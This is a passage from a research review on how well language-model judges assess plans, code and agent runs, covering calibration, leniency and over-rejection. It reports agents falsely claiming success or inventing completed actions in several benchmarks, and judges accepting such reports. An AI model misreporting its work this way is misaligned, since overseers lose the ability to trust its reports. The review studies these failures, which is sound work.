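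GPT-4's verdicts on Mystery Blocksworld were 80% accurate, but 79% of the solutions were wrong, so rejecting every solution would have been almost as accurate. The AUROC of its verdicts was about 0.51, close to chance, compared with 0.83 on ordinary Blocksworld. The two problems are identical apart from the names, so GPT-4's skill at judging block plans must have depended on familiar words.

Checking a solution usually takes less computation than finding one, so many researchers expected self-critique to work. Stechly and colleagues argue that this advantage is irrelevant if a language model does something closer to retrieval than to calculation. GPT-4's results on Mystery Blocksworld fit that account.

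### Making the judge check every action

Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had more success with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. Their loop was similar, with up to ten rounds of revision, but their prompt gave the judge the rules of the problem and told it to do three things for every action:

1. State the action and its preconditions.
2. Check whether the preconditions hold.
3. Apply the action and write out the resulting state.

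This self-critique method makes the model imitate VAL. On 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, it raised the share solved from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when the model judged each plan five times and took a majority vote. Using VAL as the judge gave 91.5%. With three to seven blocks, self-critique without voting raised the share from 57.2% to 79.5%, compared with 92.7% for VAL. On a version of Mystery Blocksworld, the share rose from 22.3% to 37.8% with voting, about the same as with VAL, so errors in judging were no longer what limited the model's performance.

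Checking every action accounted for most of the gain. On another 1,000 problems, about 56% of first plans were valid, and self-critique raised this to 79.5%. The figure was 74.4% without the rules in the critique prompt, and 64.0% when the three numbered instructions were also removed. When the prompt only asked the model to verify the plan with a chain of thought, 57.5% of plans were valid, barely more than before self-critique.

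That last prompt also made the judge too lenient. The model averaged 3.4 calls per problem, or 1.7 rounds of writing and judging, so at most about 8% of problems could have reached the round limit. Since 42.5% ended with a wrong plan, the judge must have accepted a wrong plan on at least a third of all problems.

Even with the full instructions, false acceptances remained the most common error, and false rejections were very rare. The 13-point gap between self-critique and VAL on problems with up to seven blocks is a rough estimate of how much the judge's errors lowered performance.

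The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because GPT-4 also gained 15 points on Blocksworld. Their results do conflict on Mystery Blocksworld, which several differences in setup could explain. The studies used different models and critique prompts. Bohnet and colleagues also gave the planner 16 worked examples and wrote the problems in PDDL, a formal language for planning, while Stechly and colleagues used plain English.

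Bohnet and colleagues reran ordinary Blocksworld on Gemini with the older critique templates and only one planning example. Self-critique then added 1 or 9 points in English, depending on the prompt, and 7 or 26 points in PDDL. The gain also varied by model. With the new method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 21.5 points on Blocksworld, while the smaller Gemma 2 27B gained nothing.

By late 2025, the best models could easily judge small plans. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked two models to judge directly whether plans from PlanBench, a planning benchmark, were valid. GPT-4o was right 80.4% of the time and rejected about a third of the valid plans. GPT-5, set to low reasoning effort, was right 99.6% of the time. They also had GPT-5 translate each plan into a formal model for a checking program, whose verdict depends on an accurate translation.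 Accuracy was then 95.9%, even after excluding the 7% of plans with unusable translations.

All of these studies report verdicts but no probabilities, so the judges' calibration is unknown. Bohnet and colleagues collected five votes that could have served as forecasts, but used only the majority.

Some plan judges give a number between 0 and 1 that isn't a success forecast. Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GNNVerifier*, trained a neural network to score plans that chain software tools. They took correct plans, damaged them by swapping tools or removing steps, and set the target score to e^(−c/τ), where c is the amount of damage and τ is a constant. A plan with c = τ has a target score of 0.37, but this doesn't mean that 37% of such plans succeed, because a single wrong tool might make every run fail.

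### Forecasts when the result is uncertain

A good plan can still fail when carried out. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents five problems from recent machine-learning papers, along with the data and the code for existing methods, but withheld the new method each paper proposed. The goal was to beat the best existing method, and an agent running on GPT-5 did so in 1 of 15 runs.

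In an extra run on a reinforcement-learning problem, the agent also received a short description of the paper's own method. That method had earned an average return of 4,101 in the original work, so the basic idea was sound. But the part of the agent's program meant to generate extra training data never produced any. The agent still predicted that "Returns should improve substantially" when returns were near zero. Later it described its program as being in a "strong state" when the average return was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the existing method. The agent made each of these statements after changing code or launching a job, without having tested whether the change worked.

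These remarks were selected from one run, although Garikaparthi and colleagues saw subtler versions in many others. The remarks contain no probabilities, and nobody counted how many of the optimistic ones proved right, so we can't tell from them how overconfident the agents were on average. For comparison, a forecaster who knew the overall success rate of the 15 main runs would have given each run a 7% chance of beating the existing method.

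Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected numerical forecasts for similar work in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* They had models propose 288 changes to working machine-learning programs, half meant to raise the score and half to lower it. Five models then read the program, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the right direction for 82% of the changes and explaining about half of the variance (R² = 0.49). Kimi K3 did worst, with 69% and an R² of 0.13.

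On average, all five models predicted larger changes than the ones that followed. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate large changes. When a score changed by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted a change of about 1.2. Even a well-calibrated forecaster would show this pattern, because it can't know in advance which results will be extreme. Someone using the forecasts needs to know how large the actual change tends to be after a given prediction. For Opus 5.5, the slope of predictions against results was 0.61 and the squared correlation was 0.49, so the slope of results against predictions is 0.49 / 0.61, or about 0.8. A predicted gain of one standard deviation was therefore followed by an actual gain of about 0.8 on average. The same calculation gives 0.6 to 0.7 for the other four models.

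Some of the error is unavoidable. *TasteVal* (2026), which also has models predict experiment scores, notes that a coder can implement one description correctly in several ways and that training varies from run to run. But when Bansal and colleagues had two models implement the same 66 ideas, 58 gave nearly the same result both times. So most of the variance that Opus 5.5 failed to explain was probably predictable in principle. The models predicted scores without giving probabilities, so the study doesn't measure how well they estimate their chance of being right.

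Robotics researchers measure calibration, though mostly for the models that control the robot's movements. The probability that such a model assigns to its next action could serve as a measure of confidence. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, point out that training doesn't tie these probabilities to the success of the whole task, so the two may not match.

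*VLAConf* (2026) scores several ways of estimating success directly. In one simulated test, where the robot succeeded in 73% of trials, one of the weaker methods had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.28 before the robot moved and 0.48 during the task. Its Brier score before the robot moved was 0.34, worse than the 0.20 from always forecasting 73%.

*From Language to Action* (2026) studies language models that plan a robot's actions. It compares the models' judgments of whether a run succeeded with the actual result, and finds that they sometimes judge a failed run a success. It too records only verdicts, not probabilities. Hathidara scored probabilities in simulated household tasks, but mainly to study training on outcomes, which a later section covers.

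### Checking after each step

Suppose a plan has ten steps, and each has a 95% chance of working if all the earlier ones did. The chance that the whole plan works is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Once nine steps have worked, that chance rises to 95%. Checking the result of each step removes uncertainty that reasoning beforehand could not.

Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *As Expected?*, built this kind of check into an agent. In a single call, the model writes up to five actions and a short expectation for each, such as "The robot picks up a pear from the left counter." After each action, a verifier compares the expectation with what the agent observes. If they match, the agent continues; otherwise it discards the remaining actions and makes a new plan. The model writes no expectation for actions that only gather information, since their results are unpredictable.

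In the pear example, there was no pear to pick up. An agent without the check went to the sofa and tried to put the missing pear on it. The agent with the check stopped after the failed pick-up. A judge would have had to know that the pear wasn't there to forecast this failure, while the verifier only had to compare one sentence with one image to detect it afterwards.

Judging whether an image matches an expectation isn't always easy. Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-Flash as a verifier on 300 pairs of expectations and images from household tasks, which two students had labelled. They counted failed actions as easy cases, because nothing in the scene changes, and successful ones as hard cases, because the verifier has to interpret the change. The verifier agreed with the students on 202 of 232 easy cases (87%) and 44 of 68 hard ones (65%).

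The study's precision and recall figures fit these counts exactly if every failed action was a mismatch and every successful one a match. On that assumption, the verifier missed 13% of the failures and raised a false alarm on 35% of the successes. Its accuracy of 82% is only slightly better than the 77% it would get by always answering "mismatch". False alarms are less harmful here because they only cause unnecessary replanning, while a missed failure lets the agent continue with a plan that no longer fits the scene.

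In the same sample, the agent predicted success for all 300 actions, but 232 failed. This isn't a fair measure of overconfidence, because the method has the agent write an expected result but gives it no way to express doubt.

Despite the verifier's errors, the checks recovered the performance the agent lost by planning several actions at once. In the household tasks, the agent's average score was 66.9 out of 100 when it chose one action at a time, 56.6 when it planned in batches without checks, and 67.8 when it planned in batches with checks. Planning in batches with checks had a price-weighted token cost about 29% lower than choosing one action at a time.

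A match shows only that a step had its expected effect, so an agent pursuing a bad strategy can pass every check. A check that comes after an action also can't undo it, so steps that would be hard or impossible to reverse still need a forecast.

A robot can use forecasts to decide how much of a plan to carry out before checking the scene again. In *CAPEX* (2026), a vision-language model plans a series of positions for a robot to reach and gives each a probability of success, assuming the robot reaches all the earlier ones. The system corrects these probabilities using the results of past attempts. It then carries out the plan up to the first later position whose corrected probability falls below a threshold, observes the scene again and requests a new plan.

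## Why judges believe fluent but wrong work, and when they reject good work

Most of the judges described so far accepted too much bad work. Comparing failed and successful work doesn't explain why, because the two differ in many ways. A failed patch may address a harder task, change more files and come with a more confident summary. The most informative experiments change one thing that the judge sees, such as the agent's closing message, and keep the outcome the same.

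### Taking the agent's report as evidence

An agent that handles a customer's request usually ends by telling the customer what it has done, but sometimes what it says is untrue. For example, an airline agent may announce a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. A run is a *false success* if the agent reports the task as completed but the task failed. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured how common false successes are and whether judges can recognise them.

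Most of the data come from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline, retail and telecom customers and a program checks the result. Agents built on eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced 9,876 runs, of which 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's closing message. In 616 of them (36%) the agent claimed success, in 753 it either said it couldn't finish or transferred the customer to a person, and 361 were ambiguous. A human reader agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample.

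False successes made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the result independently. The share also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

In AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps for email, payments and shopping, some coding agents record "success" or "fail" when they finish. Of 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agent had recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%). These agents ran on older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. The figure leaves out 1,042 runs in which the same types of agent stopped without recording anything. Counting those as failures lowers the share to 49%.

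To test judges, Advani chose 295 tau2-bench runs, with roughly equal numbers of false successes, honest failures and real successes. Five judges each gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task, along with a confidence level. The table shows their AUROC for ranking real successes above false ones.

| What the judge saw | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
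|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Record without the closing message | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| User requests, tool calls and tool outputs only | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Full record plus the true task specification | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – | – |

Removing the agent's closing message helped most, but it raised the average AUROC only from 0.53 to 0.56. With about 100 runs in each group, each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.08 either way. Removing everything the agent said gave an average of 0.54. Three judges received the true specification, which lists the actions the agent should have taken. They only had to compare two lists, but the specification helped them no more than removing the closing message did. A checklist and an instruction to go through the run turn by turn made almost no difference.

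Advani concludes that judges treat confident closing language as evidence of completion. In a smaller experiment that supports this more directly, GPT-4o rewrote the honest closing messages of 50 failed runs to claim success, leaving the rest of each record unchanged. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs (24%). A false report alone can therefore get failed work accepted.

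But the agent's closing message can't be the main reason that judges confuse false successes with real ones, because most of the confusion remained when judges couldn't see it. Even without it, they rated false successes as more complete than honest failures in 70% to 82% of pairs, so something in the actions themselves must have looked successful. One possibility is that agents in false successes often did change the database, but incorrectly, while agents that admitted failure had visibly given up.

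The records did contain useful clues. A simple classifier based on counts of words and word pairs, trained on runs with known outcomes, had an AUROC of 0.85 on new tasks. Its AUROC fell to about 0.70 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because the judges had no labelled examples to learn from.

The AppWorld test, by contrast, can only show which failures look more convincing, because all 200 of its runs failed. Half were false successes and half were honest failures. A perfect judge would have rejected every run and had an AUROC of 0.5, because all its forecasts would be tied. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only a list of the agent's calls to the apps, it rated the false success as more complete in 63% of pairs. This rose to 71% when it also saw the task, and to 73% with a reminder that read-only calls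 can't change anything. The same reminder helped GPT-4o, reducing its figure from 61% to 46%.

Advani suggests that the judges treated more calls as a sign of progress. This explanation is uncertain, because on the easiest tasks false successes averaged fewer calls than honest failures (23 versus 37).

### Following a coherent argument

Wrong work may also persuade a judge because the reasoning behind it sounds right. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) showed judges the same answers with and without the reasoning that produced them. The judges had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without writing any reasoning of their own.

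The results below are for 500 short factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Qwen3-32B answered 35.6% of them correctly and DeepSeek-V3.1 46.4%. Each cell gives the result without the reasoning, then with it.

| Answers by | Judge | Answers accepted | Agreement with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | 63.8% → 93.6% | 54.6% → 41.2% |
| | GPT-4o | 51.8% → 56.8% | 74.6% → 72.0% |
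| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 61.2% → 52.6% | 64.0% → 67.4% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.8% → 8.8% | 73.0% → 70.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 46.6% → 94.2% | 75.8% → 50.6% |
| | GPT-4o | 52.8% → 91.6% | 88.0% → 51.6% |
| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.0% → 95.8% | 80.4% → 49.0% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.8% → 69.8% | 90.0% → 55.8% |

Qwen3-8B, the weakest judge here, accepted 57% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers when it saw only the answers, and 91% when it also saw Qwen3-32B's reasoning. The reasoning affected stronger judges much less, and DeepSeek-V3.1 became slightly more accurate. But DeepSeek's reasoning misled every judge. With it, GPT-4o accepted 87% of DeepSeek's wrong answers, up from 17%. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning is well structured and plausible even when its answer is wrong. This fits Li's finding that judges accept failing patches more often when they come from more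 capable agents.

To find out what made the reasoning persuasive, Tu and colleagues added four irrelevant statements to the start of it, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days. They then made one or all of the statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. The answers came from Qwen3-8B and stayed the same throughout, and 44.8% of them were correct. The table shows the share of answers each judge accepted.

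| Judge | Original reasoning | Four true statements added | One of the four false | All four false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 58.8% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 13.4% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

For every judge except Llama, most of the drop came from adding true statements. Making those statements false had a smaller and less consistent effect, so the judges seem to have responded more to the flow of the argument than to factual errors. Position also mattered, as Qwen3-8B still accepted 86.0% of the answers when the four true statements came at the end. Sensitivity to flow can also make judges reject correct work. An irrelevant opening led DeepSeek-V3.1 to reject 99% of answers, although nearly half were correct.

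If a finished solution anchors the judge, the judge should do better when it decides what success requires before seeing the solution. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Let's Think in Two Steps* on about 1,300 runs by agents using websites and desktop programs. The judge first used the task and the opening screenshot to describe what a good run would involve, then read the whole run and gave a verdict.

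This made all 14 model configurations more accurate. The share of failed runs that GPT-4.1 Mini accepted fell from 60% to 35%, while the share of successful runs it rejected rose from 4% to 8%. For GPT-5, the first figure fell from 22% to 13% and the second rose from 14% to 15%. Both models therefore became better at telling good runs from bad. The bug-hunting prompt, by contrast, had lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts for good and bad patches about equally.

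On the web tasks, a judge that stated its own expectations first was right 76% of the time, compared with 66% for a judge given criteria that people had written for the benchmark. This suggests that the improvement doesn't come only from having clear criteria, regardless of when the judge receives them. But the two prompts also differed in other ways, so this is only moderate evidence for anchoring.

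Andrade and colleagues gave the judges screenshots and actions but none of the agents' commentary. With the ordinary prompt, the judges still accepted between 22% and 66% of failed runs. Judges can therefore overestimate success even when the agent gives them no false report.

### Missing the fact that decides the case

Sometimes success depends on a single detail. In one web task, the agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searched for the product and bought the first result without comparing prices, and the judge accepted the run.

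Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested whether judges notice such details by introducing one fault at a time into correct runs from a simulated support desk, where a script handles every request properly. The fault's effect is the difference between how often a judge flags the faulty runs and how often it flags their clean originals.

In 200 of the 300 faulty runs, the final reply was identical to the one in the original run. The fault might be, for example, that the agent paid a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible. A judge running on Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model, received only the request and the reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the fault, but it flagged the clean originals equally often, so it wasn't distinguishing faulty runs from clean ones.

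When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 clean ones. When it saw the same steps but was told to judge only the reply, it flagged faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than their originals. It caught every refund that was unauthorised or paid without the check, but missed 44 of the 50 runs in which the agent had looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy. The judge needed to see the deciding fact, and its instructions affected whether it used it.

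Checking every step didn't help the judge catch false statements in the reply. In 50 runs, the agent did everything correctly and then added an invented sentence, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. In that example, the judge checked all six steps, found the procedure correct and approved the run with 92% confidence. Of the four invented sentences, the judge flagged one, an apology with a voucher, in all 8 runs that contained it, but flagged the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. Mohammadi tested only two small models as judges, and larger ones may do better.

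Judges of code make similar mistakes. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, examined 15 wrong acceptances from each of eight judges. In 37% of them, the judge overlooked faulty behaviour, such as a missing check that the description explicitly required. In 32%, the judge lacked information about code elsewhere in the project that a correct solution needed to use, and in 27% the description was ambiguous. So in up to 59% of cases, the judge lacked information it needed, and reading the function more carefully might not have helped.

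### Favouring the same model's work

Two more studies support Kaddour and colleagues' conclusion that self-preference isn't the main cause of the optimism. Crupi and colleagues measured how far each judge's acceptance rate exceeded the share of functions that passed their tests. For GPT-4-turbo, the excess was 41 percentage points on its own Java functions and 19 to 35 points on other models' functions. GPT-4-turbo was the only one of the five better judges with a significant preference for its own code, and the effect was negligible by the study's measure.

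Tu and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B judge its own answers immediately after giving them. It accepted 61.4%, compared with 61.7% when it acted as an outside judge reading the same answers and reasoning. Qwen3-14B accepted 62.6% of the same answers. A judge from a different model family may have other benefits but is unlikely to remove most of the optimism.

### Rejecting good work

The study by Crupi and colleagues also provides some of the clearest evidence that judges can be too harsh. Eight models, released in 2024 or earlier, wrote functions for 374 programming problems, then judged these functions and the human-written solutions. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, but it rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, all of which had passed their tests.

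Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to language models. Selection partly explains the comparison with generated code, because they removed every problem whose human solution failed its tests, so the judges could underrate the human code but never overrate it. However, GPT-4-turbo was harsher on human code even when the code was correct. It rejected only 28% of all the passing Java functions, including the human ones, so it must have rejected fewer than 28% of the passing functions that models wrote. Difficulty could explain this as well as style, since every problem has a human solution, while the models' passing solutions are probably for the easier problems.

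In 33% of the sampled wrong rejections, the judge criticised statements that weren't in the function or said that a requirement was missing when the function met it. In another 19%, the judge misunderstood what a statement did. Some judges also rejected correct functions for being inefficient, although they were asked only about correctness.

In another experiment, the researchers took 332 functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both correctly accepted and rewrote them without changing their behaviour, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. Some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, since a judge whose verdicts vary between runs would also reject some unchanged functions on a second reading. When the researchers inserted a bug instead, GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of the Python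 functions, but part of that success came from its tendency to reject altered code even when the code still worked.

Missing evidence can also lead judges to reject good work. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes successful runs that judges rejected because the change, such as deleting an item from a database, wasn't visible on the screen. In other runs, an earlier screenshot showed that the task was complete, but the judge relied on the last one. In an extreme case, Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller of Mohammadi's two judges, flagged 397 of 400 runs as faulty, including all the clean ones.

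A judge can be overconfident in its verdicts without being optimistic about the work. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 14 models choose the better of two answers and state their confidence. GPT-4o chose correctly 50% of the time, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 39 percentage points. A judge like this tends to overestimate the chance of success when it approves a patch and underestimate it when it rejects one.

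### When to expect optimism

Whether a judge accepts too much work overall depends on its error rates and the base rate. Let f be the share of bad work it accepts, r the share of good work it rejects, and p the base rate. Its acceptance rate is higher than the base rate when

(1 − p) × f > p × r, which is the same as p < f / (f + r).

The fraction on the right is a break-even point. The judge is too optimistic on average below it and too pessimistic above it. The table gives this point for several judges, including GPT-6 Sol in Li's test of coding agents. The trivia rows are for Qwen3-32B's answers with the reasoning shown.

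| Judge and work | Bad work accepted | Good work rejected | Break-even base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trivia | 91% | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Sol, patches | 40% | 22% | 64% |
| GPT-4-turbo, Java functions | 50% | 28% | 64% |
| GPT-5, web and desktop tasks | 22% | 14% | 61% |
| GPT-5, same tasks, expectations stated first | 13% | 15% | 46% |
| GPT-4-turbo, Python functions | 35% | 54% | 39% |
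| Claude Sonnet 4.5, trivia | 2% | 79% | 3% |

Judges are therefore normally optimistic on hard tasks, where most of the work fails. Better agents raise the base rate, but they may also raise the break-even point, because judges accept more of their failed work.

A lenient judge can also look accurate when most answers are correct. Qwen3-8B answered 94% of a set of grade-school maths problems correctly. Showing the reasoning to a judge running on the same model raised the judge's accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%, simply because it then accepted 99% of the answers.

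Whether it is sensible to believe an agent's report also depends on the setting. About 82% of the tau2-bench runs succeeded, so if successful agents nearly always say so, a claim of success there is right about nine times in ten. In AppWorld, the two types of agent that assess their own work recorded "success" in 2,014 runs, but only 589 (29%) of those runs had succeeded. Advani's set of tau2-bench runs contained roughly as many false successes as real ones, so it is a harder test than judging ordinary runs.

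Even a single judge's errors depend on the type of task. With the same prompt, GPT-4-turbo accepted half of the faulty Java functions but rejected more than half of the correct Python ones, so its errors on one language would have been a poor guide to its errors on the other.

The prompt can also shift the balance between accepting wrong work and rejecting good work. Tu and colleagues told judges to accept an answer only if they were sure, so a judge that gave an answer a 60% chance of being correct could reasonably have responded "uncertain". Claude Sonnet 4.5's many rejections may therefore come from following that instruction strictly, and they don't show that its probabilities would have been too low.

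A judge prompted to score something other than correctness can even rank a model above another that passes more tests. In *DevBench*, by Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored code completions for relevance and helpfulness. It gave Mistral Medium 3.5's completions the highest average score, 9.22 out of 10, although only 32.1% of them passed the hidden tests. It gave GPT-5.5's completions an average of 6.11, although 43.5% of them passed.

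A stricter prompt can stop a judge from accepting failed work but make it reject good work. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a judge of robot videos that wrongly reported success in 26.1% of failed attempts. Tuning its instructions on three demonstrations reduced this to zero on those clips, but the judge then recognised only 68.8% of the real successes. Testing the new prompt only on failures would not have revealed the missed successes.

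## Whether more reasoning improves the forecast

Studies of judges use "reasoning" to mean three things. One is *written steps*, where the prompt asks the judge to write out an analysis as well as a verdict. Another is a larger *thinking budget*, which lets a model trained to reason at length use more tokens before it answers. The third is *investigation*, where the judge uses tools to search the code, run a program or look something up, so it can learn facts that weren't in its prompt. The bug-hunting prompt changed both the judge's instructions and how much it investigated, so we can't tell which change mattered.

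Accuracy, discrimination and calibration can also move in different directions. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" from the reasoning that a 32-billion-parameter model, R1-Distill-Qwen, had written about trivia questions, then had the model answer from the edited text. Accuracy stayed at 73% and AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.84, but ECE worsened from 0.04 to 0.11. Without the hedges, the model nearly always gave a confidence of either 95% or 65%. Those two values separated right answers from wrong ones quite well, but they were too high.

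### Asking for an explanation and a fix

The best-known evidence against longer prompts comes from two studies of short Python programs. One of them, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), gave judges a description and a correct program, and compared three prompts. The first asked only whether the code met the requirement. The second also asked for an explanation, and the third for an explanation and, if the answer was no, a corrected program. On HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems, GPT-4o accepted 52% of the correct programs with the first prompt, 22% with the second and 11% with the third. Acceptance fell less for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 59% to 53%, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 78% to 67%.

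Because every program was correct, a judge that accepted everything would have scored 100%. The follow-up paper, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), fixed this by pairing each correct program with a buggy version, for over 700 tasks. Each cell in the table gives the share of buggy HumanEval programs accepted, then the share of correct ones rejected.

| Judge | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
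|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% / 26% | 0% / 59% | 0% / 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% / 26% | 1% / 34% | 1% / 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9% / 26% | 7% / 23% | 5% / 34% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 7% / 36% | 15% / 31% | 5% / 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% / 57% | 7% / 87% | 6% / 84% |

Compared with the shortest prompt, the longest led GPT-4o to wrongly accept 4 fewer programs and wrongly reject 77 more. GPT-4o was already too pessimistic with the shortest prompt, accepting 38% of the programs when half were correct. With the longest, it accepted only 13%. The verdicts alone don't show whether GPT-4o also became worse at ranking programs or only applied a stricter threshold. Distinguishing the two would require probabilities.

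The effect on the other commercial models is less certain. When Jin and Chen ran the longest prompt again to test a remedy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 46% of the correct HumanEval programs, up from 36% in the first run. That 10-point gap is as large as the gap between Claude's results with the shortest and longest prompts. GPT-4o's increase is far too large for such variation to explain, although its starting point also varied. With a verdict-only prompt on the same benchmark, it rejected 48% of correct programs in the 2025 study and 26% in the 2026 study.

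The prompts in both studies asked for the verdict before the explanation. A language model writes its answer from left to right, so an explanation that comes after "No" can't have caused the "No". The request for an explanation changed the verdict, although both studies present their results as evidence that explaining can harm judgement. The longest prompt may even have suggested an answer, because it gave the judge further work to do only if it found a fault.

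GPT-4o sometimes rejected a correct program and then described it as correct in its explanation. Jin and Chen found 61 cases in which its explanation contradicted its verdict, and 93% were of this kind. More often, the judges' explanations supported the wrong verdict. Across all five judges, 48% of the explanations for wrong rejections claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would expose it, and 14% cited a requirement that wasn't in the description.

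In their 2025 study, Jin and Chen also tried two prompts that put the analysis first and didn't ask for a fix. In one, they asked the judge to list the program's obligations and check each in turn. In the other, they asked it to summarise what the program should do, describe what the code actually does, and compare the two. With the comparison prompt, GPT-4o accepted 85% of the correct HumanEval programs, up from 52%. Across three models and three benchmarks, this prompt raised acceptance in seven of nine cases, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in one. This suggests that written steps don't always make a judge harsher. But Jin and Chen tested these prompts only on correct code, so the judges may just have become more lenient.

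The remedy in the 2026 study is to test a judge's rejections instead of relying on its arguments. When a judge rejects a program and proposes a fix, a filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the description. If the original passes and the fix either behaves the same way or breaks something, the filter changes the verdict to "yes". If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands. Wrong rejections on HumanEval fell from 55% to 16% on average across the five judges. Wrong acceptances rose slightly for most judges, including from 0% to 2% for GPT-4o.

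Those figures overstate how much the filter could help forecast success, because the benchmark's tests define which programs are correct. A judge forecasting whether a program will pass hidden tests can't run them, so it would have to rely on the generated tests alone.

### Models trained to reason before answering

Models trained to reason at length are better at judging code than models without this training. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to competitive programming tasks. One answer in each pair was correct and the other wasn't, so guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 82% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 80%, while the judges without reasoning training all scored below 60%. Even the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B scored 66%, compared with 56% for a 70-billion-parameter model trained specifically as a judge.

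The prompt told general-purpose judges to write their own solution before comparing the two answers, but this apparently wasn't enough for them to match the reasoning models. However, most of these comparisons are between different models, and the reasoning models were also newer. In the closest match, between two 32-billion-parameter models derived from Qwen2.5, the reasoning model scored 68% and the one specialised in code scored 57%. A second study, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), also found reasoning judges more accurate, even when the other judges had worked examples, scoring criteria or a reference answer.

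Choosing between two programs is easier than forecasting the success of one. When Jiang and colleagues had ten reasoning models score each program separately from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs tied. Counting each tie as half correct, the models ranked the correct program higher in 45% to 69% of pairs. QwQ-32B scored 69% this way, compared with 77% when it saw both programs together. Reasoning may therefore improve success forecasts less than it improves pairwise choices, since a forecast usually concerns one piece of work at a time.

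Yoon and colleagues measured calibration, which CodeJudgeBench does not. They compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models built on the same or a closely related base model. Each model answered questions from six datasets and stated its confidence by choosing one of ten ranges. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC. Greater accuracy explains only part of this improvement. On trivia, R1-Distill-Qwen was right 73% of the time and its non-reasoning counterpart 72%, but R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE was 0.04 and its counterpart's was 0.13.

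The comparison of Qwen3 with its reasoning on and off should be set aside, because its published scores with reasoning on are identical to those of a different model, QwQ, on all six datasets. One set was almost certainly copied by mistake. The comparison would otherwise be the cleanest test, because only the reasoning setting changes.

In a better-controlled test, Yoon and colleagues showed ordinary models three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and asked them to reason in the same way. On trivia, GLM-4's ECE, for example, fell from 0.15 to 0.03 and its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.80, while its accuracy changed by less than two points. Ordinary step-by-step text didn't produce these improvements. The researchers also cut off each model's text at successive points and asked for its confidence. The reasoning models' calibration steadily improved as the text went on, but the ordinary models'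 generally didn't.

### Larger thinking budgets

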